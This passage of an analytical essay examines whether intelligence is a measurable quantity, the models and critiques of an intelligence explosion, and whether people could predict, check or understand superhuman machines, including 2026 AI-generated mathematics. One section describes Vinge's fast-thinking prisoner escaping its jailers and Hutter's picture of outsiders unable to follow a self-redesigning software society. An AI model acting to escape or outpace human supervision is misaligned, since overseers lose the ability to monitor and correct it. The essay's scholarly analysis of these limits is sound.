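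Defenders may reply that minutes are better than index points because time has equal steps and a true zero, so four hours is twice as long as two. But METR uses time to label the difficulty of tasks, and a system that can complete tasks twice as long isn't necessarily twice as capable. Similarly, a child with a reading age of 12 reads as well as a typical 12-year-old, but not necessarily twice as well as a child with a reading age of 6.

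As Ord notes, METR's tasks take people 16 hours at most, and METR says it cannot use them to estimate longer horizons. If a model completes nearly all of them, the results give little evidence of how long a task would have to be for the model's success rate to fall to half. METR therefore calls its values for the strongest recent models unreliable, although GPT-5's 214 minutes is well within the range.

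Ord adds that a model with an infinite time horizon would complete computer tasks of this kind with perfect reliability, however long they were, but that this would not make it infinitely intelligent. It might still lack creativity, or need far more examples than a person to learn something new.

### Ten per cent a generation

The central step in Chalmers's argument for superintelligence is the proportionality thesis, that gains in intelligence bring proportionate gains in design ability. This thesis relies on intelligence coming in amounts. If each generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, a human score of 100 is followed by 110, 121, 133 and so on, and the 49th generation scores more than 10,000.

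Chalmers considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious way the thesis could fail. A gain of 10 per cent might lead to one of 5 per cent, then 2.5, and so on. Each machine would still design a better one, but the total gain would never exceed about 21 per cent.

He also admits that if his argument works for one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail for a rescaled version, perhaps a logarithmic one. If we take base-10 logarithms of the scores above, people score 2 and the next generations score about 2.04, 2.08 and 2.12. Each generation adds the same amount, so the percentage gain keeps shrinking. By the 49th generation the score has only doubled, even though that machine is at over a hundred times the human level on the original scale.

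To address this, Chalmers considers only measures that fit our intuitions well enough for "far above human level" to mean what people expect. This is sensible, but intuitions about amounts of intelligence are vague. Everybody agrees that Einstein was more intelligent than a mouse, but few could say whether he was ten times or a million times more intelligent. People are better at judging, without a percentage, whether a machine can do things that nobody could do before.

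### Growth that reaches infinity

To study acceleration, modellers often replace separate generations with an equation for intelligence, *I*, at time *t*:

d*I*/d*t* = *I*ᵖ

The left-hand side is the speed at which intelligence grows, and the exponent *p* describes how strongly that speed depends on current intelligence. The threshold is 1, as it is for the combined strength of Cunningham and colleagues' two loops. Growth is exponential when *p* is 1 and slower when *p* is less. When *p* is greater than 1, intelligence reaches infinity in a finite time, which is 1/(*p* − 1) if intelligence starts at 1.

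| Time | *p* = ½ | *p* = 1 | *p* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 2.10 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 2.24 | 2.69 | 100 |
| 1 | 2.25 | 2.72 | infinite |

The last column is 1/(1 − *t*), the same function as the chess score that went to infinity. Intelligence also becomes infinite when the exponent is only slightly above 1, but later, at time 10 with *p* = 1.1 and at time 100 with *p* = 1.01.

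The exponent also depends on the scale. If we convert the last column back to the steady chess score, *p* falls from 2 to 0. Milder changes of scale can leave *p* above 1. For example, if *p* is 2 for some measure, it is 1.5 for the square of that measure and 3 for its square root. Ord shows that taking logarithms doesn't remove the infinity, because when a quantity grows without limit, so does its logarithm. But logarithms can turn faster-than-exponential growth into ordinary exponential growth. Reaching infinity therefore survives more changes of scale than faster-than-exponential growth does, as long as neither scale has a ceiling.

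Ord's main criticism of these models is that they treat improvement as continuous, whereas a machine needs time to design and train its successor. He calls this the generation time. If it never falls below a week, at most 52 generations fit into a year, and 52 finite improvements cannot add up to infinity. Improvement can reach infinity in a finite time only if the generation times shrink towards zero fast enough for their total to be finite. Times that keep halving, as in Chalmers's example of ever faster machines, meet this condition, but times of 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on add up to infinity.

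Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero, since manufacturers need years to develop new chip-making equipment and companies need months to train a large model. This is a strong objection to the Singularity in the strict sense, and it holds whatever scale is used for intelligence, because generation times can be measured with a clock. In one scenario he finds plausible, the growth rate rises while machines take over the research, then levels off, giving fast exponential growth, and falls as the machines approach some limit.

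He is also unsure whether anyone in the field believes a real quantity will become infinite. Modellers usually claim only that such a curve might fit for a while, possibly while capabilities grow many times over. That is a reasonable use of the equation, but the curve has to fit for long enough to matter.

### Thorstad's five objections

In his 2024 paper, Thorstad accepts for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea. He then gives five reasons to doubt that it will grow as fast as defenders of the Singularity suppose.

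1. The growth would be extraordinary, so it requires extraordinary evidence.
2. Good ideas become harder to find.
3. A single bottleneck can slow the whole process.
4. Improvement runs into physical limits.
5. Intelligence grows more slowly than the computing power behind it.

To show how extraordinary the growth would be, Thorstad calculates that a quantity growing at 2 per cent a year takes almost 350 years to multiply by a thousand. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence grows that much within 18 months. Past acceleration is also poor evidence that acceleration will continue. World population growth accelerated for much of the twentieth century, and a famous model from 1960 predicted that the population would become infinite by 2026. Demographers now expect it to level off at around 11 billion.

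Thorstad thinks Chalmers gives far too little evidence for the proportionality thesis. Chalmers argues that Alan Turing's ability to design machines was only slightly greater than an average person's, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that this is one example from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. He adds that Chalmers switches between intelligence and design ability, since some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but couldn't have designed a computer. Both replies seem right. Ord, who takes an intelligence explosion more seriously, warns that measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion without strong assumptions about the shape of the curve.

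### Harder ideas and more researchers

Good evidence supports the claim that ideas get harder to find. According to Thorstad, a billion dollars of research produced more than 40 approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. He also reports that the research needed to keep doubling the capacity of computer chips rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014.

Whether research productivity has fallen can depend on the unit, as the example of chips shows. By Thorstad's figures, the best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. A doubling in 1972 added 3,500 transistors, and the last doubling before 2022 added 57 billion. Researchers became less productive if we count doublings, but far more productive if we count transistors added. The drug figures don't have this problem, because nobody counts drugs in doublings.

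Defenders have a more direct reply. As in Cunningham and colleagues' model, better AI might add to research faster than ideas get harder to find. Ord describes a version in which *A* is the efficiency of AI software, and doubling it doubles the number of AI researchers that a company can run on the same chips. The growth rate of *A* is then proportional to:

*A*^(λ − β)

Here λ measures how much extra researchers help, allowing for wasted effort when many work at once, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Suppose λ is 0.8 and β is 0.5. When efficiency doubles, the extra researchers multiply the growth rate by 1.74 and harder ideas divide it by 1.41, so it rises by about 23 per cent. If β were 0.9 instead, the growth rate would fall by about 7 per cent.

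The question is therefore whether λ is greater than β, and Thorstad's examples don't settle it. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) concludes that diminishing returns would probably not prevent an explosion, but warns that this rests on limited data and simplified models. Ord adds that the model describes an explosion of efficiency or research labour rather than intelligence. Companies could run more and more copies of an AI researcher without it becoming more intelligent.

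The objection about bottlenecks, such as the code reviews at Anthropic, is harder to answer. In AI research as a whole, the obvious candidate for a bottleneck is computing power for experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) finds that the outcome depends on whether extra AI researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power. If they cannot, software alone could cause an explosion only if past discoveries sped up new ones so much that human researchers could have set it off without AI. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* calls the evidence on this point mixed.

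Human work is another possible bottleneck. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) presents a model in which long-run progress depends on the slower of two processes, the growth of effective computing power and the removal of tasks that only people can do. More efficient machines are of limited use if people still have to make every important decision.

*Rebooting the Singularity*, a reply to recent philosophical critics, partly avoids these disputes by separating a weak version of the singularity hypothesis from a strong one. It argues that the weak version has much better support and is nearly as worrying for AI safety. This is a fair defence of the worry, but a critic could accept it and still reject the intelligence explosion that Good described.

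### Intelligence as a logarithm

Thorstad's fifth objection depends heavily on the choice of scale. He cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil exploration, in which computing power grew exponentially and performance improved at best linearly. For chess and Go, the survey used Elo ratings, which are logarithmic, as Ord points out. A player rated 400 points above an opponent has odds of winning of about 10 to 1, and one rated 800 points above has odds of about 100 to 1. A program that gains 400 points every few years therefore improves linearly in Elo but exponentially in its odds of beating the same opponent.

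This weakens the objection but doesn't establish the opposite, because there is no more reason to treat the odds as the true measure of chess ability than to treat Elo as the true measure. Thorstad invited defenders to produce a plausible measure that rises exponentially, and METR's time horizon is an obvious candidate. But meeting his challenge this way proves little, because anyone can make a linear measure exponential by changing its unit.

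Altman agrees with Thorstad about the shape of the curve. In his post "Three Observations", he wrote that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources" used to train and run it. On this view, raising spending from 10 million dollars to 100 million adds as much intelligence as raising it from 100 million to a billion. He also wrote that as intelligence increases linearly, its value to society grows faster than exponentially.

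"Intelligence Is Not a Quantity", a 2026 essay in Notes from the Circus, quotes both claims and objects that nobody has shown intelligence to have equal steps. It follows the psychologist Joel Michell, who argued in 1997 that larger amounts of a real quantity are made up of smaller ones. Two one-metre planks laid end to end measure two metres, but there is no known way to combine two people with an IQ of 70 into one with an IQ of 140. The IQ scale also has no zero.

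The objection is a good one against Altman's first claim. If he defines intelligence as the logarithm of resources, the claim is true but uninformative. If he means it as a discovery, he needs an independent measure of intelligence whose steps are equal in size, and neither Elo nor the Epoch index has equal steps unless we assume a particular formula.

Taken together, however, Altman's two claims can be stated without mentioning intelligence. Suppose that ten times the resources adds one step of intelligence, and each step multiplies the value to society by 100. Then ten times the resources produces a hundred times the value, however large the step is and whatever it is called. Growth faster than exponential would mean that the multiplier rises with each step. The combined claim is a prediction about costs and returns that may well be false, but economists could check it.

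### Hours and dollars

Defenders of the Singularity can best answer the objection by measuring what machines accomplish in physical or economic units. Cunningham and colleagues track the computation needed to train a model to a fixed standard. Ord imagines AI making research ten times as fast, so that each year brings a decade of progress, and thinks this could be dangerous even if the pace never increased again. Hours, joules and dollars add up as lengths do, so "ten times as fast" has a definite meaning, and people who disagree about the nature of intelligence can still agree on the measurement.

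Even when progress is measured in physical units, how steady it looks can depend on which measure is chosen. Suppose engineers cut a car's fuel consumption from 4 litres per 100 kilometres to 3, then 2, then 1. Consumption falls by the same amount each time, but the distance the car covers on a litre rises by increasing amounts, from 25 kilometres to 33, 50 and 100, and would be infinite if the car used no fuel. Computation per model and models per unit of computation are related in the same way. Still, a driver can work out the cost of a journey from either figure, whereas an intelligence score of unknown scale wouldn't allow that kind of calculation.

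Economic units are less stable because they depend on what people want. The Notes from the Circus essay describes a translator who earns less after machine translation arrives but is no less intelligent. It also cites a reported agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft that tied the arrival of human-level AI to about $100 billion in profits, and objects that a firm could earn this from a product nobody would call a mind. Prices are therefore a good guide to a machine's economic importance but a poor one to its abilities.

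Output also depends on how many copies of a model are running, as well as on each copy's ability. A company that doubles its chips can run twice as many copies of the same model and may finish much more work, though no copy has improved. To separate these effects, researchers could hold the number of chips fixed and record how long successive models take to reach the same result. That would give a meaningful rate of improvement for the chosen task. Ord warns, however, that even unlimited efficiency might not make machines good at work that nobody can grade automatically.

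A smaller measurement problem remains when the results are all different. For example, anyone who predicts that machines will do a century's medical research in ten years has to say which discoveries would count as a century's worth.

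## Whether machines can pass beyond human understanding

The usual definition of the Singularity also includes the claim that people will no longer understand the course of events. This claim is ambiguous. It might mean that people cannot predict what machines will do, cannot keep up with them, cannot check their results, or cannot grasp those results even in principle.

| What people cannot do | A familiar case | What would remove the limit |
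|---|---|---|
| Predict | The weather a month from now | Better measurements and faster computers, up to a point |
| Keep up | A stock exchange where programs place thousands of orders a second | A recording, and time to study it |
| Check | A sum of a billion numbers | A reliable calculator |
| Grasp even in principle | Calculus, for a dog | Nothing, while the dog keeps a dog's mind |

None of these cases requires intelligence to be a single quantity. Each concerns what particular people or animals can grasp about a particular subject. Forecasters can fail to predict the weather even though it has no intelligence. A dog will never learn calculus, whether or not anyone can rank dogs against parrots and octopuses. Two minds might each grasp something that the other cannot, so the last limit doesn't put all minds in one order.

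Only the last limit is absolute. Time, tools or computing power can push back the others, though sometimes not far. If forecasting errors double every two days, keeping a forecast accurate for ten more days requires starting measurements 32 times as precise. Some events, such as the decay of a single radioactive atom, may be unpredictable in principle. If so, machines cannot predict them either and have no advantage over humans there.

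### Predicting what comes next

Vinge wrote that science-fiction writers had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future". They had once set stories of galactic empires in a remote post-human age, and now even interplanetary empires seemed to belong to that age. He expected developments once thought a million years away to arrive within a century. He said he had only analogies, such as the rise of humankind, for what would happen a month or two after the Singularity.

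Nick Szabo thought this definition was far too broad. If a singularity is a point past which nobody can predict, he wrote, then the stock market is "an ongoing, rolling singularity", and so is most of the weather. Futurists are notoriously bad at forecasting, so he wondered what was new about an unpredictable future.

A reader replied in the comments that people can predict a good deal about share prices and the climate. Share prices tend to rise over the long run, and extreme swings are more common than a bell curve would suggest. Climate scientists argue about whether the world will warm by zero or five degrees, but a million degrees is not in dispute. By contrast, we could not predict whether people, or anything at all, would exist after Vinge's Singularity. The reader thought the best available forecast would be a maximum-entropy guess, which spreads probability evenly over the possibilities.

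Entropy measures how much uncertainty a forecast leaves. In bits, it is:

H = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

The sum runs over the possible outcomes, and *p* is the probability of each. If rain and no rain are equally likely, the entropy is 1 bit. A forecaster with good grounds for a 90 per cent chance of rain reduces it to 0.47 bits. Forecasts for later dates are less certain, but even a year ahead the forecaster can use averages to rule out a blizzard in London in July. On the reader's account of Vinge, there would be no averages to use.

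This is a good answer to Szabo, since it separates ordinary uncertainty from complete ignorance. But complete ignorance is hard to define. If the possible outcomes are that humanity survives or dies out, giving each an equal probability makes the chance of survival 50 per cent. If we split survival into prosperity, poverty and captivity, the same rule makes it 75 per cent. Equal weights on tests of ability had the same defect, because the result depended on how the examiner divided up the tasks.

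Vinge also predicted more about the future than his metaphor of a wall suggests. He thought human extinction was possible, expected machines of roughly human ability to still be used for lowly tasks such as signal processing, and predicted that any attempt to ban the technology would fail because of competition.

Another of Szabo's replies is harder to answer. Few people in the early 1950s foresaw the sexual revolution, and few in the 1440s could have described a society in which most people read. He called such changes "unpredictably unpredictable", because nobody knew beforehand that they would be so hard to foresee. If people who lived before printing and contraception were also unable to foresee what would follow, then Vinge's wall is a common feature of large changes. Another reader thought this change would be much larger, and compared us to early humans without language trying to imagine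 life with it. That may be right, but the Singularity would then be an extreme case of a familiar kind of change.

People may be able to predict what a capable machine will achieve without being able to predict the steps it will take. Anyone who could predict every move of the world chess champion could play as well as the champion, but any spectator can predict that the champion will beat a beginner. The spectator only has to know who is better at chess and that both players want to win. If people were unsure what a machine was trying to achieve, knowing how skilled it was would be much less help in predicting the result.

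Bostrom remarked that someone falling into a black hole may not notice crossing the horizon. If "everything still seems the same as before", as The Week quotes him, then neither the ordinariness of daily life nor Altman's own impression is evidence of whether we are in the Singularity, as Altman has announced. An astronaut who knew the mass of the black hole could calculate when the ship would cross, but nobody has a theory of AI progress that would allow such a calculation. Bostrom himself saw only the "first stirrings" of machines improving themselves.

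### Keeping up with the pace

Vinge argued that a machine need only be fast to escape human supervision. He imagined a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than the jailers. The prisoner would get through a year of thought every 32 seconds, and would have decades to plan in half an hour of the jailers' time.

Hutter examined how such a process would look to outsiders. He imagined a society of software minds that keep redesigning the computers they run on. If they use a fixed amount of matter, the explosion is inward, and outsiders can watch safely. At first the outsiders make recordings and study them in slow motion, falling further behind. Later their instruments are too slow even to record, and they can measure only coarse properties such as heat. Hutter doubted that they would still connect what they saw with intelligence, and thought it would be to them "another interesting physical,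 rather than societal, phenomenon".

The lag grows quickly. Suppose the software society starts at human speed and doubles its speed every year, while outsiders take a year to study each year of its history. After ten years the society will have lived through 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 years, and the outsiders will have studied ten. Even if every recorded year is intelligible, the outsiders will never get to most of them.

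The software minds could slow down and pass on their findings at a rate people can absorb, as Hutter pointed out, but a human brain can take in only so much. Attaching computers to the brain would help only until the artificial part did nearly all the thinking. If the explosion were outward, using up more and more matter, getting out of its way would be more urgent for outsiders than understanding it.

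Hutter also gave a mathematical reason to expect that humans would not understand a very advanced society. A society that runs on information has good reasons to compress it. Any visible pattern in a message can be used to shorten it, so a fully compressed message has no visible pattern and looks exactly like random noise. A very advanced society might therefore look like random noise too.

Hutter's argument is mathematically correct, but it concerns how information is encoded rather than its content. A compressed photograph also looks like noise to someone who doesn't know the file format, yet anyone with the right program can view it. Encrypted data looks like noise too, and producing it doesn't require superior intelligence. Working systems also include some repetition because it helps correct errors and makes things quicker to find. However the software minds stored their thoughts, outsiders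 could still see the factories they built and the medicines they sent out. Hutter's argument shows that eavesdropping on such a society might be hopeless, but not that its ideas would be too difficult for people to understand.

Mathematicians encountered the problem of pace on a small scale in the autumn of 2026. OpenAI began training a new internal model on 28 August. By 21 September the model had solved more than 100 long-standing open problems, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, and its progress had surprised the company's own mathematicians. On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by the model, grouped into 372 families of related results.

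OpenAI had given an unreleased model about 4,000 problems. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, most results came from one fixed procedure and took, on average, as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. A specialist who needed a month to understand each family of results would need 31 years to understand them all.

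TechRadar's *Sam Altman defends OpenAI’s science blitz* reported that some academics called the influx a "giant bomb" and that Altman refused to slow down. The financier Alexander Gerko had already said that there are not enough mathematicians to process what AI produces, according to thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. This is a shortage of people and hours. A group of 372 willing specialists could finish the reading in a month, unless the papers were too hard to read.

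### Checking what machines produce

Checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. Factorising 8,051 by trying each prime in turn takes twenty-three attempts, ending with 83, but checking that the answer is 83 × 97 takes one multiplication. So a less capable checker can sometimes supervise a more capable solver, and nobody has to rank the two by intelligence.

In mathematics, a program can check proofs. Lean is a language in which people or machines write out a theorem and its proof so fully that a computer can verify every step. The part of Lean that accepts or rejects a proof has no mathematical insight and only applies fixed rules.

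Sources differ on how many of OpenAI's results came with such proofs. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* gives about a third, while Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, found complete Lean certificates for 42 per cent of the 372 problems. They also report OpenAI's claim that the model fully solved 63 per cent of these problems and settled special cases of another 27 per cent. Within four days of the release, three proofs had been withdrawn and 14 others had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal in research mathematics. The independent advisory group that OpenAI had consulted did not endorse the findings, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

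One striking result concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose nontrivial zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The Riemann hypothesis is that all these zeros have a real part of exactly 1/2. In a 199-page paper, the model proved that none has a real part above 7/8. Until then, mathematicians could exclude only a thin, narrowing region. The full hypothesis, which an Anthropic researcher claimed in November to have proved with Claude, would imply this result.

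Even with a Lean certificate, someone has to check that the formal statement matches what mathematicians meant. When Lean subtracts whole numbers, it never goes below zero, so 3 − 5 is 0. A user who forgets this and asks for a whole number n smaller than 5 such that n − 5 = 0 will get one, with a valid proof. On 10 October, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements in OpenAI's release matched the original problems. They saw little risk of a mismatch in the zeta result, since its statement is nine lines long and uses the standard library's definition of the function. Someone else had also rerun the check.

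Other results have weaker support. One is a claimed proof by the model that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, whether it has a solution in fractions. An individual equation may be easy, as with *y*² = *x*³ − 2, which has the solution *x* = 3, *y* = 5. The 62-page general proof depends on two other new results from the same release, which were also unconfirmed, so anyone who wants to be sure of it has to check all three.

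The formal version of a proof can also differ from the written one. In September, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid motion, with a Lean proof attached. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof does not match the paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Hansen thinks the code probably contains a solution, and OpenAI says that its models may have found two different proofs. If so, people cannot learn why the verified proof works by reading the paper.

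In late October OpenAI claimed a proof that Yang–Mills theory, part of the basis of particle physics, is mathematically sound. It kept the 1,147 pages private while a committee of five physicists considered them, so outsiders could not check the proof, regardless of how difficult its ideas were.

A machine's work is easiest to check in mathematics. A company that follows a machine's advice on reorganising its hospitals may wait years to learn whether the advice was good, and may never know whether other advice would have been better. People's ability to check such advice could remain limited for a long time, though a careful trial might shorten that time.

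### A checked proof and an understood one

A proof checker determines whether a proof is valid, but mathematicians usually also want to know why the theorem is true. For example, the first few odd numbers add up to a square: 1 + 3 = 4, 1 + 3 + 5 = 9, and 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16. The proof checker Lean would immediately accept the following proof that this always happens. Suppose that the first *n* odd numbers add up to *n*². The next odd number is 2*n* + 1, and *n*² + 2*n* + 1 = (*n* + 1)², so the pattern always continues.

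Adding a row along the bottom, a column down the side and one coin in the corner turns a square of *n* rows of *n* coins into the next larger square. This takes 2*n* + 1 coins, which is the next odd number. A person who sees this understands why consecutive odd numbers, starting from 1, add up to squares. They can also adapt the idea to the even numbers, which build up rectangles of *n* by *n* + 1 coins, so that 2 + 4 + 6 = 3 × 4. Verifying the first proof does not give a program any result about even numbers.

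Understanding in this sense comes in degrees, and it varies a lot across the October results. Mathematicians were soon able to say something useful about the zeta proof. Leech and colleagues describe its contribution as making two existing methods of comparison compatible, and point to a follow-up paper that builds on it. The mathematician Frank Calegari called it "a very strong intermediate result" that nobody had imagined reaching without also proving the full hypothesis. A person had edited the zeta paper to make it easier to read.

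Many of the other manuscripts had no such help. In 24tv.ua's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки* (2026), the mathematician Melissa Lee describes a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on a problem that had long interested him and found it so unclear that he would have rejected it immediately as a journal referee. Lee asked ChatGPT about one of the headline results, and it called the result a serious hallucination. The result could still be right, so a second model's opinion seems a poor substitute for a formal check.

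At a meeting at the Royal Society in London on 29 October, leading mathematicians complained about papers that Hindustan Times described as "almost impenetrable to human minds". Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London said the companies were doing only one part of the job. OpenAI had released summaries of its model's reasoning for only ten families of results. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* promised better explanations and citations in future releases. The company also planned to pay for workshops on understanding the results, and its advisory group called the release the start of a process, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026). So far, the trouble may be bad writing and lack of time. Nobody has shown that any of these proofs contains an idea that mathematicians cannot learn.

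Checking proofs is becoming much faster. In September, Anthropic's AI agents took 11 days to translate the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into about 13 million lines of code that a computer could verify. By November, Anthropic said the same job took 30 hours. A person reading one line a second for eight hours a day would need about 450 days to get through the code.

But people can also produce a proof that no one person understands. The classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of mathematical symmetry, took mathematicians many years and tens of thousands of pages. In November the company Axiom Math announced that its AI had formalised the whole proof, which Quanta Magazine notes no human had fully understood. The AI found 96 errors in 47 published papers, all minor and correctable. Mathematicians had rightly relied on the theorem for decades by trusting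 one another's partial understanding of the proof.

### Teaching grandmasters what a machine knows

If machines do develop ideas that people lack, researchers can try to teach those ideas to people. Lisa Schut and colleagues tried this with chess in a study published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025. They used AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo Zero. AlphaZero taught itself chess the way its predecessor had taught itself Go, and it became far stronger than any human player.

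AlphaZero's neural network turns each chess position into a long list of numbers. The researchers compared lines of play the program preferred with lines it had considered and rejected, and searched for a direction in these numbers that separated the two. Each direction was a candidate concept, but it came without a name or an explanation. To find concepts that were new to people, the researchers kept the directions that patterns in AlphaZero's own games accounted for better than patterns in human games did.

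They then tested whether each concept could be taught. They trained a weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated the concept, then gave it new positions of the same kind. They counted the concept as teachable if the weaker version now chose the strong version's moves more often.

In the final stage, four top grandmasters first solved positions by themselves, then studied AlphaZero's preferred moves and the lines of play behind them, and then solved new positions based on the same concepts. All four found AlphaZero's move more often in the new positions than in the first set, although some improved much more than others.

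This is encouraging, because these players already knew nearly everything that people know about chess, and they still learned from a short course. But the study had only four players, showed each of them a few dozen positions, and had no control group. If a player faces a dozen positions in a round, one lucky guess raises the score by about eight percentage points. Some of the gain might also come from warming up, or from realising that the odd-looking move is usually the right one.

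The researchers discarded the concepts that the weaker program could not learn, which may include the ones that the grandmasters could not have learned either. So the study shows that people can learn some of AlphaZero's concepts, but leaves open how many. A player might also choose the right move without understanding it, just as a pupil can imitate a good style without being able to say why it works. To test for understanding, researchers could change a position slightly and ask the player whether the same idea still applies.

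### Whether some ideas are closed to people

The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that no machine could have ideas that people could not, in principle, understand. He calls people universal explainers, meaning that they can create and understand any explanation that any being could. His argument starts from computers.

1. A universal computer can carry out any computation that any other computer can, given enough time and memory.
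2. A person can do the same, with paper for extra memory.
3. Explaining and understanding are kinds of computation.
4. So a person can understand whatever a machine can, given enough time and memory.

On Deutsch's view, machines could surpass people only in speed and memory, and people could add more of both by using computers. Vinge doubted that a dog's mind, however fast, would ever arrive at a human insight, and he expected a similar gap between people and the strongest machines. Deutsch can agree about the dog, because he thinks universality is a threshold that people have crossed and dogs have not, but he thinks there is no second threshold above it.

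The philosopher Colin McGinn had defended the opposite view in a 1989 paper, "Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?". He calls a mind cognitively closed to something if its ways of forming concepts can never lead it to grasp that thing. A monkey can understand things that a rat cannot, and neither will ever have the concept of an electron. McGinn saw no reason why humans should be free of such limits.

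His main example is the link between brain and consciousness. We know our experiences by looking inward and the brain's cells and chemicals by examining it, but neither method acquaints us with both. He concluded that some natural property connects the two and that we cannot form a concept of it, though a different kind of mind might find it obvious.

Deutsch objects that if part of reality could not be explained, our explanations of everything else would suffer, because what happens there could affect what happens here. He regards belief in such a region as no better than belief in the supernatural. This seems too strong. Newton explained the tides by the pull of the Moon and the Sun without being able to explain why masses attract each other. His account of the tides was still good, and would have remained so even if nobody had ever learned more about gravity.

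The weakest part of Deutsch's case is the step from computing to understanding. Searle's man in the room follows every instruction for handling the Chinese messages correctly without understanding them. Similarly, a person with enough time and paper could work through a superhuman machine's program line by line and have no idea what it was thinking about. Deutsch needs the stronger claim that people can learn to do the machine's thinking themselves.

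His second step doesn't guarantee that. A mobile phone's chip could run almost any program that fits in its memory, but many phones install only programs that the manufacturer approves. Human brains might likewise be physically able to support any kind of thought but able to learn only certain kinds. McGinn could accept everything Deutsch believes about computation and still say that humans can never learn some ideas.

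People have learned to think about curved space and quantum particles, which evolution did nothing to prepare them for, and nobody can point to an idea that a healthy mathematician has proved unable to learn. This supports Deutsch's view, but a list of things people have understood leaves out any ideas they couldn't understand, and such ideas might never come to our attention. If a machine ever tried to teach us one and failed, Deutsch could blame the teaching or ask for more time. Evidence is therefore unlikely to refute his view soon, and it can't do much to confirm it.

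### An explanation that takes a thousand lifetimes

Deutsch's phrase "enough time and memory" allows for a great deal of time. A mathematician who carefully reads ten pages a day, 250 days a year, for 40 years reads 100,000 pages. An explanation of 100 million pages would take a thousand such careers. By Deutsch's standard it is still understandable, because a person could learn what is on any given page.

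A thousand mathematicians could divide up the explanation, each passing a summary to the next. The group might then be able to use the explanation, find mistakes in it and extend it. But every member would have to take most of it on trust, as mathematicians did with the classification of the finite simple groups. Szabo wrote in his essay that one human mind cannot fully understand even one other, and people get along reasonably well with a partial understanding of their colleagues. Partial understanding may be enough here too, provided the summaries are honest and someone can check them.

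A long explanation may also get shorter. Students now learn in a few weeks what took Newton years to work out, because later writers found better ways to explain it. But some proofs cannot be made short enough for a person to read. Suppose a formula could take the length of any theorem of arithmetic and give a maximum length for its shortest proof. A computer could then decide whether any statement has a proof by searching through all the proofs up to that length. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no computer can decide this for every statement, so there is no such formula. For some fairly short theorems, therefore, even the shortest proof must be too long for a person to read in a thousand lifetimes, and for others it must be too long for any machine that could ever exist.

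Between these extremes, there may be theorems whose proofs are short enough for a machine to find and check but too long for any person to read. They still count as understandable if the question is whether the human mind is the right kind to follow them, and Deutsch may be right that only speed and memory separate us from the machines. But Vinge was writing about events that people would have to live through, and an explanation that takes a thousand careers to read would be no more useful to them than one they could never grasp.
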